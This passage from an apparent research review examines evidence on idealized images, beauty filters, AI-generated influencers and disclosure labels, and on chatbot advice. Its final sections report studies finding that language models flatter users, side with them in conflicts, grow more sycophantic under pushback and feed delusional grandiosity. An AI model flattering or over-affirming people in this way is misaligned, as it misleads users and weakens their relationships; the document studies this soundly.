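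Bould and colleagues also cite two older experiments that varied a model's weight and got the opposite result. In one, women were less satisfied after seeing a woman's face pasted onto an overweight body than onto a slim one. In the other, which had only 40 participants, people rated their own attractiveness lower after seeing a cheese advertisement with a heavier model. Neither experiment measured how participants felt beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

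The results also depend on who takes part. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* (Jackson, Ye and colleagues, 2021) studied a craze on Chinese social media in which women showed that their waist was narrower than a sheet of A4 paper (about 21 centimetres). In the experiment, 205 women each saw pictures of thin peers passing this test, thin peers without the paper, or peers of average size. The three groups ended up about equally dissatisfied. But among those who saw the test, women with more long-standing dissatisfaction felt worse afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for how they had felt just before. This did not happen in the other two groups, although one of them also saw thin women. The effect may therefore have come as much from the idea of a test that one can fail as from the thin bodies themselves.

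*Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults* (Castellanos Silva and Steins, 2023) found similar differences between people. In the study, 226 adults spent three minutes looking at Instagram pictures, either of conventionally ideal men and women or of people with varied bodies, including some with acne, body hair or an amputated leg. Dissatisfaction rose in the first group and fell in the second. The difference depended on how strongly participants tended to compare themselves with better-looking people and how far they had internalized the ideal. In the reference-point formula, people with stronger tendencies of this kind would give the pictures a larger weight *w*. In earlier experiments with social media images, a habit of comparing predicted stronger reactions in six of the eight that tested it, whereas internalization usually made no difference.

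An average can hide such variation. If a quarter of women have a moderate reaction (*d* = 0.54) and the rest don't react at all, the overall average is about 0.14, which matches Ferguson's figure. An experiment that recruits mainly dissatisfied women will find a larger effect than one that recruits whoever is available on campus, even if both are accurate.

Some of the clearer results may also come from weaknesses in the research. A woman who rates her body, sees twenty pictures of models and then rates her body again can easily guess what the researchers expect, and may answer accordingly. Only 26 of 43 social media experiments published by 2020 concealed their purpose. Reviewers who list which experiments found an effect, instead of averaging the results, give a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published.

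Most of these experiments cannot distinguish harm through comparison from harm through belief, because they measured satisfaction without asking participants what they thought was normal. Several asked how much participants had compared themselves with the people in the pictures. In four of the earlier social media experiments, those who compared more felt worse, as one would expect if comparison causes the harm. Rodgers and colleagues predicted the same result in their much larger experiment, but according to Kara-Yakoubian, their data did not support the prediction. Perhaps people cannot accurately report a comparison that takes a fraction of a second, or the pictures affect them in some other way.

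### Influencers who do not exist

All these experiments used pictures of real people, though some were retouched. Virtual influencers are invented characters with social media accounts, whose creators post pictures of them at the beach or the gym as human influencers do. They might do more harm than human influencers because their creators can give them bodies that no human influencer could match. They might also do less, because people prefer to compare themselves with others like them, and an invented character is less like them than a real person is.

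Researchers could test whether findings about human models apply to artificial figures by randomly assigning women to see either human influencers or virtual ones with similar bodies, clothes and poses. If both groups became equally dissatisfied with their bodies, the findings would probably apply. The groups would have to be large, because researchers could easily miss a small difference with only about 100 women in each.

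Comparing pictures of influencers with pictures of houses or landscapes could reveal an effect of the influencers but not whether the idealization causes it, which is the weakness that Bould and colleagues criticized. AI-generated women of ordinary size and looks would be a better comparison, and would also show what a developer could gain by changing the default. Experiments with labels address the separate question of whether it helps to tell viewers that a figure is artificial.

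### Filters and other images of oneself

A beauty filter shows users an ideal version of their own face. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz ran the main experiment on how seeing this version affects them. Dolan (2025) reports in *Social self-comparison* that Schroeder had seen a TikTok video in which a woman used software to shrink her body, called the result her ideal and said it motivated her to lose weight. Schroeder wondered whether people might suffer more from comparing themselves with an altered version of themselves than with someone else.

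The experiment had 187 American participants, mostly women, with an average age of 36. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three tasks. One group applied a subtle face-slimming filter to their own image. Another watched a video of someone else using the same filter. The third applied a filter that only tinted their image blue, which controlled for the effect of looking at oneself on a screen.

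People who slimmed their own image compared themselves more often with what they saw than people who watched someone else did. They also had more thoughts typical of body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice. They reported a wider gap between their current and ideal bodies, a stronger wish to lose weight and more negative attitudes toward fat people. When asked what mattered about their bodies, they ranked weight and attractiveness higher relative to qualities such as energy. They were also more likely to prefer the filtered image to their real appearance.

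These participants had applied the filter themselves, so they could hardly have mistaken the image for an unfiltered one. If the filter made them feel worse, it was probably because they compared themselves with the image rather than because they believed something false, and a rule against deception would not have protected them.

The evidence that the slimming filter does more harm than the blue tint is stronger than the evidence that seeing one's own filtered face does more harm than seeing someone else's. People who saw their own filtered face used an app, while those who saw someone else's watched a video, so the activity differed too. The questions about comparison also differed, since one group reported comparing themselves with their own image and the other with a stranger. Soman and colleagues, whose 2026 review includes this experiment, also list group sizes of 63 for the slimming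 filter, 79 for the video and 45 for the blue tint. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes this uneven would occur only about 1 time in 100. Some people may have given up on the app, and if they differed from those who stayed, the groups were no longer comparable.

An earlier experiment by Mills and colleagues is a reason for caution, because women who retouched a selfie felt no more or less attractive afterwards than women who left theirs untouched. The results may differ because retouching gives people a sense of control that an automatic filter does not, or because the two experiments measured different things.

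Few other experiments bear on the question. Soman and colleagues screened 517 papers and found only eight that met their criteria. Of these, they classify only Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's as a randomized experiment, though another report combined three experiments with a survey. In those three experiments, virtual mirrors and makeup tools tended to widen the gap between people's actual and ideal attractiveness, but for some people the gap narrowed, depending on how they had felt about their looks beforehand. None of the eight studies measured body appreciation, so they could hardly have detected an improvement in it. The studies tested filters and avatars rather than full portraits from an image generator.

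The review's most useful finding for developers is that the problems seem to come with idealization rather than with altered images in general. In a survey of 536 people who used live video filters, self-acceptance was lower among those who used them more to present an ideal self, and higher among those who used them to present themselves as they are or to become something else entirely. Another study linked appearance-enhancing filters to body dissatisfaction but found no such link for silly ones. These are correlations among people who chose their own filters, and someone who already dislikes her face has more reason to pick a filter that improves it. Researchers could test the idea by randomly turning an app's beautifying effects on or off for different users.

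### A survey of Mexican children

López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, report a much stronger relationship than most experiments have found. They surveyed 302 children aged 6 to 12 in Mexico City and Guadalajara, all of whom used apps with AI filters, avatars or face editing at least once a week. The correlation between exposure to these tools and body satisfaction was −0.42. Children with up to an hour and a half of exposure a day averaged 3.0 on a four-point satisfaction scale, and those with more than three hours averaged 2.1, a gap equivalent to a *d* of about 1.4.

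Years of daily use could conceivably have an effect this large, but the survey cannot show that they did. All the answers come from one point in time, and children who are unhappy with their looks may turn to filters for that reason. The exposure score makes this problem worse because it combines how often children used the tools with how much they liked the resulting image and identified with it. A girl who dislikes her face may be especially fond of the altered version, which would raise her exposure score even if she used the app no more than her classmates.

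Something else could also cause both the heavy use and the dissatisfaction. López López and colleagues did not record family income, total screen time, body weight or puberty. Unlike a six-year-old, a twelve-year-old may feel awkward about her changing body and also have her own phone. Children who spend three hours a day with filters may also sleep less or see less of their friends. Every child in the survey used the tools, so there is no group of non-users for comparison.

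Children were more satisfied when their parents supervised their use and talked with them about it (a correlation of 0.31). López López and colleagues regard this as protective, and it may be, but attentive parents probably also help their children in many other ways.

The paper's figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The averages and spreads for children with low, medium and high exposure imply that exposure explains about 17% of the variation in satisfaction, but the paper reports 9%. The survey is a good reason to study young children, about whom there is very little research, but a poor basis for estimating how much filters harm them.

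### From a few minutes to months of use

Experiments can show cause and effect, but usually only over a few minutes. Most experiments with social media images lasted between one and ten minutes, and Scientific American quotes Gruest as saying that the fitspiration studies showed people roughly 10 to 27 images, which someone scrolling through a feed could see in a minute.

How far such a result applies to daily use depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose that one session lowers a woman's satisfaction by an amount *δ*, and that a share *ρ* of any drop still remains when the next session begins. If she keeps going, her total drop levels off at:

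*δ* / (1 − *ρ*)

With a *δ* of 0.2 standard deviations, the total is 0.2 if nothing carries over from one session to the next, 0.4 if half does, and 2 if nine-tenths does. The same small laboratory effect could therefore mean almost no lasting harm or a great deal. The formula holds only if every session has the same effect. If people get used to the pictures, *δ* shrinks and the total may never build up.

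The second study by Bould, Carnegie and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *ρ*. Straight after the task, the dissatisfied women who saw widened bodies had gained about 1 point more than those who saw narrowed ones. A day later, about 0.6 points of that difference remained, or roughly 60%. If the same fraction lasted from each day to the next, daily sessions would increase the difference to about two and a half times its size after one session. In the first study, whose participants were not especially dissatisfied, one session produced a difference of about 0.3 points, so repeated daily sessions should produce one of nearly 0.8.

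A later trial by some of the same researchers found no such accumulation. In *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*, Bould, Noonan and colleagues (2020) gave each of 93 women aged 18 to 30 a laptop to take home. Twice a day for a week, the women spent five minutes on a memory task with pictures of eight women, which the researchers had altered to make the bodies look underweight, overweight or neither. They saw an average of more than 1,900 pictures. After the week, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their own size. Those who had seen underweight bodies were about 0.6 points more satisfied than those who had seen overweight ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

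The pictures did change what the participants considered normal. At the end of the week, they judged 90 photographs of other women. Those who had seen underweight bodies called about six more of the photographed women overweight, and six fewer underweight, than those who had seen bodies of ordinary weight. Seeing overweight bodies had the opposite effect. A third of the participants had finished their last session more than six hours earlier, so the shift was not just a brief visual illusion.

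In this trial, thin images distorted people's sense of what is normal without making them less satisfied with themselves. The slimming filter seems to have done the reverse, making people feel worse without misleading them. A researcher who had measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the week of pictures had no effect, and a developer relying on that conclusion might overlook harm caused by distorted beliefs. For example, a woman who comes to see healthy bodies as overweight could misjudge her daughter's weight even while feeling fine about her own.

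The trial cannot rule out some loss of satisfaction. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.56 points to a rise of 0.88 in the group that saw underweight bodies, relative to the group that saw ordinary ones. A 0.56-point drop would be a *d* of about 0.28, the same as the average in the 2008 meta-analysis. The participants were healthy young women without eating disorders, and they had to remember which woman they had just seen, which may have left them little attention for comparing themselves with her. The pictures also lacked the names, likes and admiring comments that accompany pictures in a feed.

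Two other trials were closer to real use. Casale and colleagues had women and men look at the real Instagram profiles of attractive people of their own sex for a week. The women became somewhat less satisfied with their bodies (*d* = 0.26), while a comparison group that saw no profiles did not change. Krug and colleagues sent women fitspiration images over a week and asked them during the day how they felt. The images did not affect their satisfaction with their weight, muscle tone, health or sex appeal.

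These trials don't suggest that a week of exposure does much more harm than a few minutes, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a year's exposure, and they tested still pictures of other people. People may also change their behaviour in ways that take more than a week to appear. Gruest interviewed people who skipped social events to work off what they had eaten that day, and only those in their late twenties had decided they no longer wanted to see fitness content.

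### Men and adolescents

Of the 43 social media experiments published by 2020, 36 recruited only women and one recruited only men. The few results for men suggest that the type of ideal matters. In the trial by Casale and colleagues, male participants were as satisfied after a week of seeing attractive men's profiles as they were before. In another week-long study, by Yee and colleagues, men became much more dissatisfied with their muscles after fitspiration images than after neutral ones (*d* = 1.10), but less dissatisfied after pictures of very thin people (*d* = 0.68). A thin body is evidently not an upward comparison for someone who wants to be bigger. Pictures of muscular, shirtless men, which image generators tend to produce, are therefore more likely to harm men than pictures of handsome faces.

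The large experiment by Rodgers and colleagues supports this, since its hypermuscular images lowered men's satisfaction too. Castellanos Silva and Steins also included men, but only 40. The pictures seemed to lower the men's mood, as they did the women's. The change was not statistically significant, but even a moderate effect could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

Parents and lawmakers worry most about adolescents, yet only two of the 43 experiments recruited them. The average participant was about 22, and most were university students. Younger people would probably react more strongly, since their bodies are changing and they are still working out how they compare with others. But a fourteen-year-old may also follow different people, use different filters and care about different features, so adolescents' reactions could differ from students' in kind as well as in strength.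 Women over 40, whom generators rarely depict, are almost as rare in the research as adolescents.

Researchers have an ethical reason to avoid showing children pictures that may harm them. They could instead, for example, recruit child volunteers and turn off the beautifying filters on a random half of the children's phones for a few months, which wouldn't expose anyone to more idealized pictures than usual. If the children without filters became happier with their faces, that would be far better evidence of harm than the Mexican survey.

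## Experiments that tell people the ideal is not real

Several experiments have tested whether knowing how idealized pictures were made protects people from their effects. Researchers show everyone the same pictures and tell only some viewers how they were made. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that comparing an AI-generated face with a photograph cannot separate the effect of the image from any effect of what viewers believe about it. Changing only the label keeps the image the same, so any difference between the groups must come from the label.

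The design tests only the belief the label corrects. A viewer who learns that a woman in a picture doesn't exist may still overestimate how many real women look like her.

### AI-generated influencers

The most direct test so far is *Filtering Trust* (2026), published in the International Journal of Eating Disorders. In it, 296 women who regularly use social media viewed and rated ten AI-generated Instagram images of female content creators. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the women about AI's role in creating the images. Before and after viewing, everyone completed two measures of body image and one of trust in technology.

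Body satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures (p < 0.001). The falls did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.117 on one measure and 0.693 on the other), so the information had no detectable protective effect. Trust in technology fell more among the informed women (p = 0.010), which suggests that they had taken in the information.

The study rules out a large benefit from the information but not a modest one. If the groups were equal in size, the p-values for body image correspond to differences of about 0.18 and 0.05 standard deviations between the groups' average changes. The true difference in the first case could plausibly be as large as 0.4.

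The study also had no group that saw neutral images. The women may have rated themselves lower the second time partly because they had spent several minutes thinking about appearance, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. Earlier experiments that used travel photographs as a comparison make it likely that the images contributed, but *Filtering Trust* cannot show by how much, or what share of the harm was removed by telling the women that the ideal was not real.

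Some of the uninformed women may have guessed that the images were artificial, in which case many women in both groups knew. In *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies*, Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni tested 24 young adults, and the women among them recognized 91% of the female bodies that an AI tool had exaggerated. Participants had much more trouble recognizing subtler edits made with ordinary phone apps. Influencer images from a good generator may be closer to those subtler edits.

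*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) tested whether people recognized the influencers as artificial. Its young adult participants received a disclosure label, some teaching about AI-generated influencers, both, or neither. The label and the teaching each improved recognition, but recognizing the influencers as artificial did not prevent harmful comparisons or the lower well-being associated with them. People who felt well informed after the teaching reported higher well-being, but this is a correlation, and confident people may be more likely to report both.

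Bennett suggests that viewers worry about what other people will expect of them, which could explain why knowing the truth helped so little. Illness may also play a part. Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026). Perumal had also seen girls as young as 12 ask in the comments how to get the body of an AI-generated woman. These girls hold a false belief, since no exercise routine produced that body. A label they noticed and understood could keep them from trying to copy it, but an experiment that measures only body satisfaction would not detect this benefit.

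Labels do even less for people who never see the images but are later judged by people who have. Alvero and colleagues had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Depending on their group, participants saw some profiles with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or very attractive AI-generated faces. Everyone also assessed the same twelve real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of these candidates, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs. The group that had seen AI-generated faces also found the candidates slightly less trustworthy. The retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was mild, so the comparison doesn't show that AI faces are worse than equally attractive real ones.

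Nobody told these participants which faces were artificial. But in a separate part of the research, people could generally tell the AI-generated faces from the real ones, so many participants may have known. Researchers could repeat the experiment with labels to find out whether employers judge the next applicant more fairly when they know that a face is artificial.

### Disclaimers on retouched photographs

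Researchers had tested disclaimers on retouched photographs for years before AI-generated influencers appeared. McComb and Mills reviewed 15 such experiments in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* (2020). Overall, the disclaimers did not reduce women's body dissatisfaction or improve their mood after they saw pictures of thin women.

Some disclaimers increased dissatisfaction. Warning labels did so among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies and had internalized the thin ideal, and labels that described the specific alterations did so among women who often compared themselves with others. York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019) argues that people internalize an image even when someone tells them it isn't real.

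Some disclaimers did not even change what viewers believed. Livingston, Holland and Fardouly (2020), in *Exposing digital posing*, tested captions in which people who posted idealized images admitted that the images were unrealistic. Viewers found the images just as realistic with these captions as without them, and compared themselves just as much. Their mood and satisfaction also suffered. This is weak evidence that comparison hurts people who know the images are unrealistic, because the captions had not convinced these viewers. Fardouly and Holland, in *Social media is not real life*, tested disclaimer comments on 164 American women aged 18 to 25 and found that the images worsened body image with or without the comments.

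Labels can also draw attention to the body. Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013), in *Reality check*, tracked the eyes of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements. Total attention to each body part did not differ significantly between advertisements with and without labels. But reading a label that mentioned a particular body part appeared to lead women to look at that part. A label stating that a model's thighs were slimmed may therefore encourage readers to look closely at her thighs and then at their own.

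An article in The Conversation argues that women may take the labels as evidence that beauty is important, since they show that even professional models need correcting. It also points out that a label does not show how much the retoucher changed. Viewers can rarely work this out themselves. MacCallum and Widdows describe an experiment in which more than half of participants failed to notice that a photograph had been airbrushed, and believing that retouching was common did not help them notice.

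More detail doesn't clearly solve the problem. Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Illegally beautiful?*, showed 480 American adults an Instagram advertisement for an invented skincare brand. The advertisement had either no disclosure, a general note about retouching, a note that named the retouched area, or one that described the exact changes. The two more detailed notes reduced trust in the brand. None of the notes had a significant direct effect on how much people compared their bodies with the influencer's.

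The researchers also estimated an indirect effect, in which lower trust made people more critical of the advertisement and so less inclined to compare themselves with the influencer. With the most detailed note, this reduced comparison by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The note's estimated direct effect was to increase comparison, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The indirect effect is less certain than the effect on trust, because the researchers randomly assigned the notes but not people's trust.

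Other research suggests that the right information can help. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2018), Vendemia and DeAndrea showed pictures to 360 female students. Those who believed the pictures were edited were less likely to internalize the thin ideal. If the effect lasted, it could matter more than a brief change in satisfaction, because a woman who hasn't adopted the ideal has less reason to compare herself with the next picture.

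"Reality check" comments also worked better than most labels. PsyPost reports that they protected young women against some of the dissatisfaction that idealized Instagram photographs caused. According to *Retouched or Unaltered?* (Nerini, Matera and colleagues, 2022), the comments stressed that most women do not look like the woman in the picture. Unlike a retouching label, which addresses how an image was made, they correct a belief about real bodies. Because the comments come from other people, they may also reassure a viewer that nobody expects her to look like that. If so, some of the harm depended on beliefs that an "AI-generated" label does not correct.

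Longer programmes have had some success as well. *Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults* combined 20 randomized trials with 5,251 participants and found small to medium improvements in body dissatisfaction, comparison and internalization. Results varied widely, and there were signs that trials that found no effect had gone unpublished. Many of these programmes teach people to resist the thin ideal or be kinder to themselves, which takes more effort than reading a label and doesn't depend on whether a particular picture is real.

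### Showing the real counterpart

Someone can also show the original photograph instead of describing the retouching. On Instagram, "Instagram vs reality" posts pair an idealized picture of a woman with a more natural one. Tiggemann and Anderberg tested these posts on 305 women aged 18 to 30 in *Social media is not real* (2019). The women saw either the pairs, only the idealized pictures or only the natural ones, for five seconds each (Salon, 2019). According to Nerini and colleagues, women who saw the pairs or only the natural pictures ended up less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw only the idealized ones.

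In *The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation*, Liu, Miedzobrodzka and Veldhuis (2025) ran a similar experiment with 265 women, using both pictures and videos. Women appreciated their bodies more after seeing pairs of ideal and real posts. Unexpectedly, they also appreciated them slightly more after seeing only idealized posts. The idealized posts may have inspired them, or people may tend to give a higher answer the second time. A group that saw neutral posts would have helped to separate these explanations. Such a group would also have helped to explain the fall in *Filtering Trust*.

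Nerini and colleagues did include such a group. They edited a young woman's mirror selfie, taken in her bedroom with a dog on the bed, to make her body look thinner. A third of their 105 participants saw only the edited picture. Another third saw it and then saw it again beside the original, with a note explaining that many people edit the photographs they share. The rest saw the room and the dog without the woman. The table shows the average answers.

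| Measure | Edited picture only | Edited picture, original and note | Room without the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| How retouched the picture seemed (1–10) | 4.00 | 8.49 | – |
| Attractiveness of the edited woman (1–10) | 6.37 | 6.37 | – |
| Thin-ideal internalization (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Acceptance of cosmetic surgery for social reasons (1–7) | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Body dissatisfaction (1–6) | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.31 |

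Showing the women the original picture clearly corrected their beliefs about the edited one, but they found the edited woman just as attractive. They internalized the thin ideal less than women who saw only the edited picture, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and were less open to cosmetic surgery for social reasons, such as pleasing a partner. Their body dissatisfaction was no lower.

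The three groups' dissatisfaction did not differ significantly. Because the edited picture had not clearly done any harm, this result doesn't show that harm survived the correction. The questionnaire also asked about lasting habits, such as dieting out of worry about one's shape, which a minute with one photograph would hardly change. Nerini and colleagues suggest using a more sensitive measure of how people feel in the moment.

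The original photo can help where a label fails because it shows how much the retoucher changed. It also shows that even the woman in the picture doesn't look like that, so viewers may be less likely to think anyone expects them to.

But showing the original also adds an ordinary body to what the viewer sees, so it doesn't isolate the effect of correcting a belief. Suppose the average woman's attractiveness is 50, the edited picture scores 65 and the original scores 55. In the reference-point formula, a viewer who gives pictures a weight of 0.3 raises her standard by 4.5 points after seeing only the edited picture, but by 3 points if she sees both and averages them. A third of the harm disappears even if she learns nothing about retouching. The result from Tiggemann and Anderberg fits this explanation, since natural pictures alone also left women less dissatisfied than idealized ones did.

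Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by pairing each edited picture with an unedited picture of a different woman. If these pairs helped viewers as much as pairs showing the same woman, the benefit would come from seeing an ordinary body. If only pairs showing the same woman helped, the benefit would depend on seeing what the retoucher had changed.

This question matters for image generators because a wholly generated woman has no original. A developer could generate a plainer version of her, but that version would also be invented, and the developer could make the difference between the two as large or small as it liked. An image editor avoids this problem because it starts from the user's own photograph. The app that improved a woman's face while adding a dog could show her both faces side by side and let her choose. For generated people, the nearest equivalent is to show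 ordinary people alongside the idealized ones, which would help only if viewers benefit from seeing the ordinary bodies themselves.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Many lawmakers have nevertheless chosen disclosure. These are some of the main rules and the harms they could reduce.

| Rule | What it requires | In force since | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, France and Norway: retouched advertising | A label on advertising images in which someone has altered a model's body | 2013, 2017 and 2022 | Belief |
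| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on generated content, visible disclosure of deepfakes, and notice to people who are talking to an AI | August 2026, with extra time for marks from older generators | Belief |
| New York: synthetic performers | A conspicuous disclosure in advertisements that show an artificial performer | June 2026 | Belief |
| California SB 243: companion chatbots | Notice that a companion is an AI if users could reasonably think it human, and regular reminders for minors | January 2026 | Belief and possibly substitution |

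The rules on retouching require the kind of label that has performed worst in experiments. Israel's law also bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, as *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* explains. The ban changes the pictures themselves, so it could reduce the harm from comparing oneself with them as well as the harm from believing they are real. But laws about altering photographs of models may not cover generated images of women who never existed, because there was no original photograph to retouch.

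The EU's rule on visible labels may not cover the picture of the woman at the beach either. The rule applies to deepfakes, which the AI Act defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. She resembles no one in particular. The company behind the generator still has to mark her picture in a form that software can detect, but the mark helps viewers only if the app or website they are using reads it and shows them a label. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* notes that California and China have also introduced rules on labelling AI-generated content.

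Platforms also label some AI-generated content, but not consistently. Axios reports that Meta lets users identify their posts as AI-generated and may label some itself, while TikTok encourages creators to label such content. Axios still found many apparently AI-generated bodies without labels. Partial labelling could mislead people if they assume that unlabelled pictures are real.

New York's rule applies more clearly to the woman at the beach, because it covers artificial performers who are not recognizable as any real person. An advertiser who knowingly uses one without disclosing it faces a $1,000 penalty the first time and $5,000 after that. But the rule covers only advertising, so it doesn't apply to a picture someone posts for fun. Viewers also learn from the disclosure only that the woman is artificial, and in *Filtering Trust* that information did not measurably protect women's body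 satisfaction.

SB 243's notice that a chatbot is an AI could help a person who mistakes a companion for a human being, but the man who complains to his companion about his sister already knows it's an AI. It would be more useful to tell him that the companion sympathizes with nearly everyone. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, users who understood how a chatbot chose its evidence were much harder to mislead, and the notice doesn't explain how it chooses. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether people thought advice came from an AI or a human, flattering advice affected them either way.

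The reminders for minors come at least every three hours by default and also suggest taking a break. They are the only disclosures in the table that might reduce substitution, because a teenager who takes a break might call a friend. But a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might never see a reminder. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, covers users of all ages and requires a notice at the start of a conversation and then every three hours.

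Disclosure laws could also reduce harm by changing what companies publish. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers in which disclosing a virtual influencer's AI identity reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of a video. Advertisers who lose customers this way have a reason to use fewer artificial people, so viewers would see fewer of these pictures whether or not the label itself helps them. But an advertiser could replace an artificial model with an equally thin human one, which would require no AI disclosure.

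## Experiments with affirming and aspirational advice

A chatbot that gives advice can idealize the person asking or the future that person hopes for. For example, it might tell a man who quarrelled with his sister that he was right to be annoyed, or tell an aspiring baker that her idea is strong and her plan will work.

Only some of this advice can be checked for truth. Someone could find out what the sister said, but no record would show whether the man was in the right. Researchers can at best ask many people for a verdict and compare it with the chatbot's. A forecast that the bakery will probably succeed is easier to test, at least across many similar ventures. But if the chatbot describes the baker's first morning behind the counter, with a queue at the door, there is no forecast to test.

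### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues did the most thorough work on flattering portrayals of the user, and published the final version in Science in March 2026. They sent 11,587 queries to 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another language model judged whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do.

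For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The remaining queries described harmful acts, such as lying and forging signatures, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

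In summary, Cheng and colleagues say the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice.

Two details make the results less dramatic. The rates exclude responses that took no clear side, and a typical model took a side on only about 22% of the harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of them. A model that judged the Reddit posts by coin toss would also have sided with half of the writers. The ordinary requests are better evidence that models favor the user, because people answered them too and their answers can be compared with the models'.

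Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do, most often about health or work. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% against 9%). One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", is close to the bakery answer. The grader was a Claude model and looked for excessive praise and agreement, not just any endorsement, so the 9% isn't comparable with the higher figures from Cheng and colleagues.

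### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm them about as often as commercial systems do or to disagree.

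Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got affirmation and people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a test of style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
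| Imagined conflict, with a test of source labels | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. Judging by the reported margins of error, the live chat had an effect of roughly *d* = 0.6 on feeling right and about 0.26 on willingness to repair. In the letters participants wrote, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

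The affirming replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. This may explain the replies' effects, though Cheng and colleagues did not vary it separately.

The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, rather than from affirmation making them surer. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants must have been in the right, and a chatbot that urged them to apologize gave them the worse advice. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions that day but did not check whether anyone reconciled. A later trial, described in the next section, followed people's close relationships for three weeks.

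### Style, labels and ratings

Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and informal and the other neutral and machine-like. The style did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. In the rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths, too, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than the praise. A companion app that stopped using endearments but kept taking the man's side would probably affect his quarrel just as much.

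Labeling advice as AI-written didn't protect people either. In the second experiment, participants read identical machine-written replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who believed they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it shifted their view of the conflict about as much. The label told them who had written the reply but gave them no information about the conflict itself.

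Participants who saw the adviser as more objective reacted more strongly to affirmation. Some described the affirming chatbot as "fair" or "honest" even though it had only repeated their own view. Labeling the adviser as a machine could even strengthen this impression if people assume that machines don't take sides.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the affirming model more, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to return to it. Developers who train on such ratings will therefore tend to produce flattering systems. However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* notes that OpenAI recalled an update to one of its models in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

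### Are chatbots too hopeful about the future?

A chatbot's flattery can extend to predictions about the user's future. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which people had become caught up in delusions. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. They told one user that an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP", and another that interviews and job offers would follow. These are extreme cases, and they don't show what chatbots usually tell someone who hopes to become a baker.

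The broadest attempt to measure optimism in ordinary forecasts is by Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about business, health, study and other matters. For each one they asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, which should add up to 100%. They then calculated:

skew = *P*(success) − (100 − *P*(failure))

They count a positive skew as optimism. Fourteen models had a positive skew, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while two of Anthropic's larger models had a negative one.

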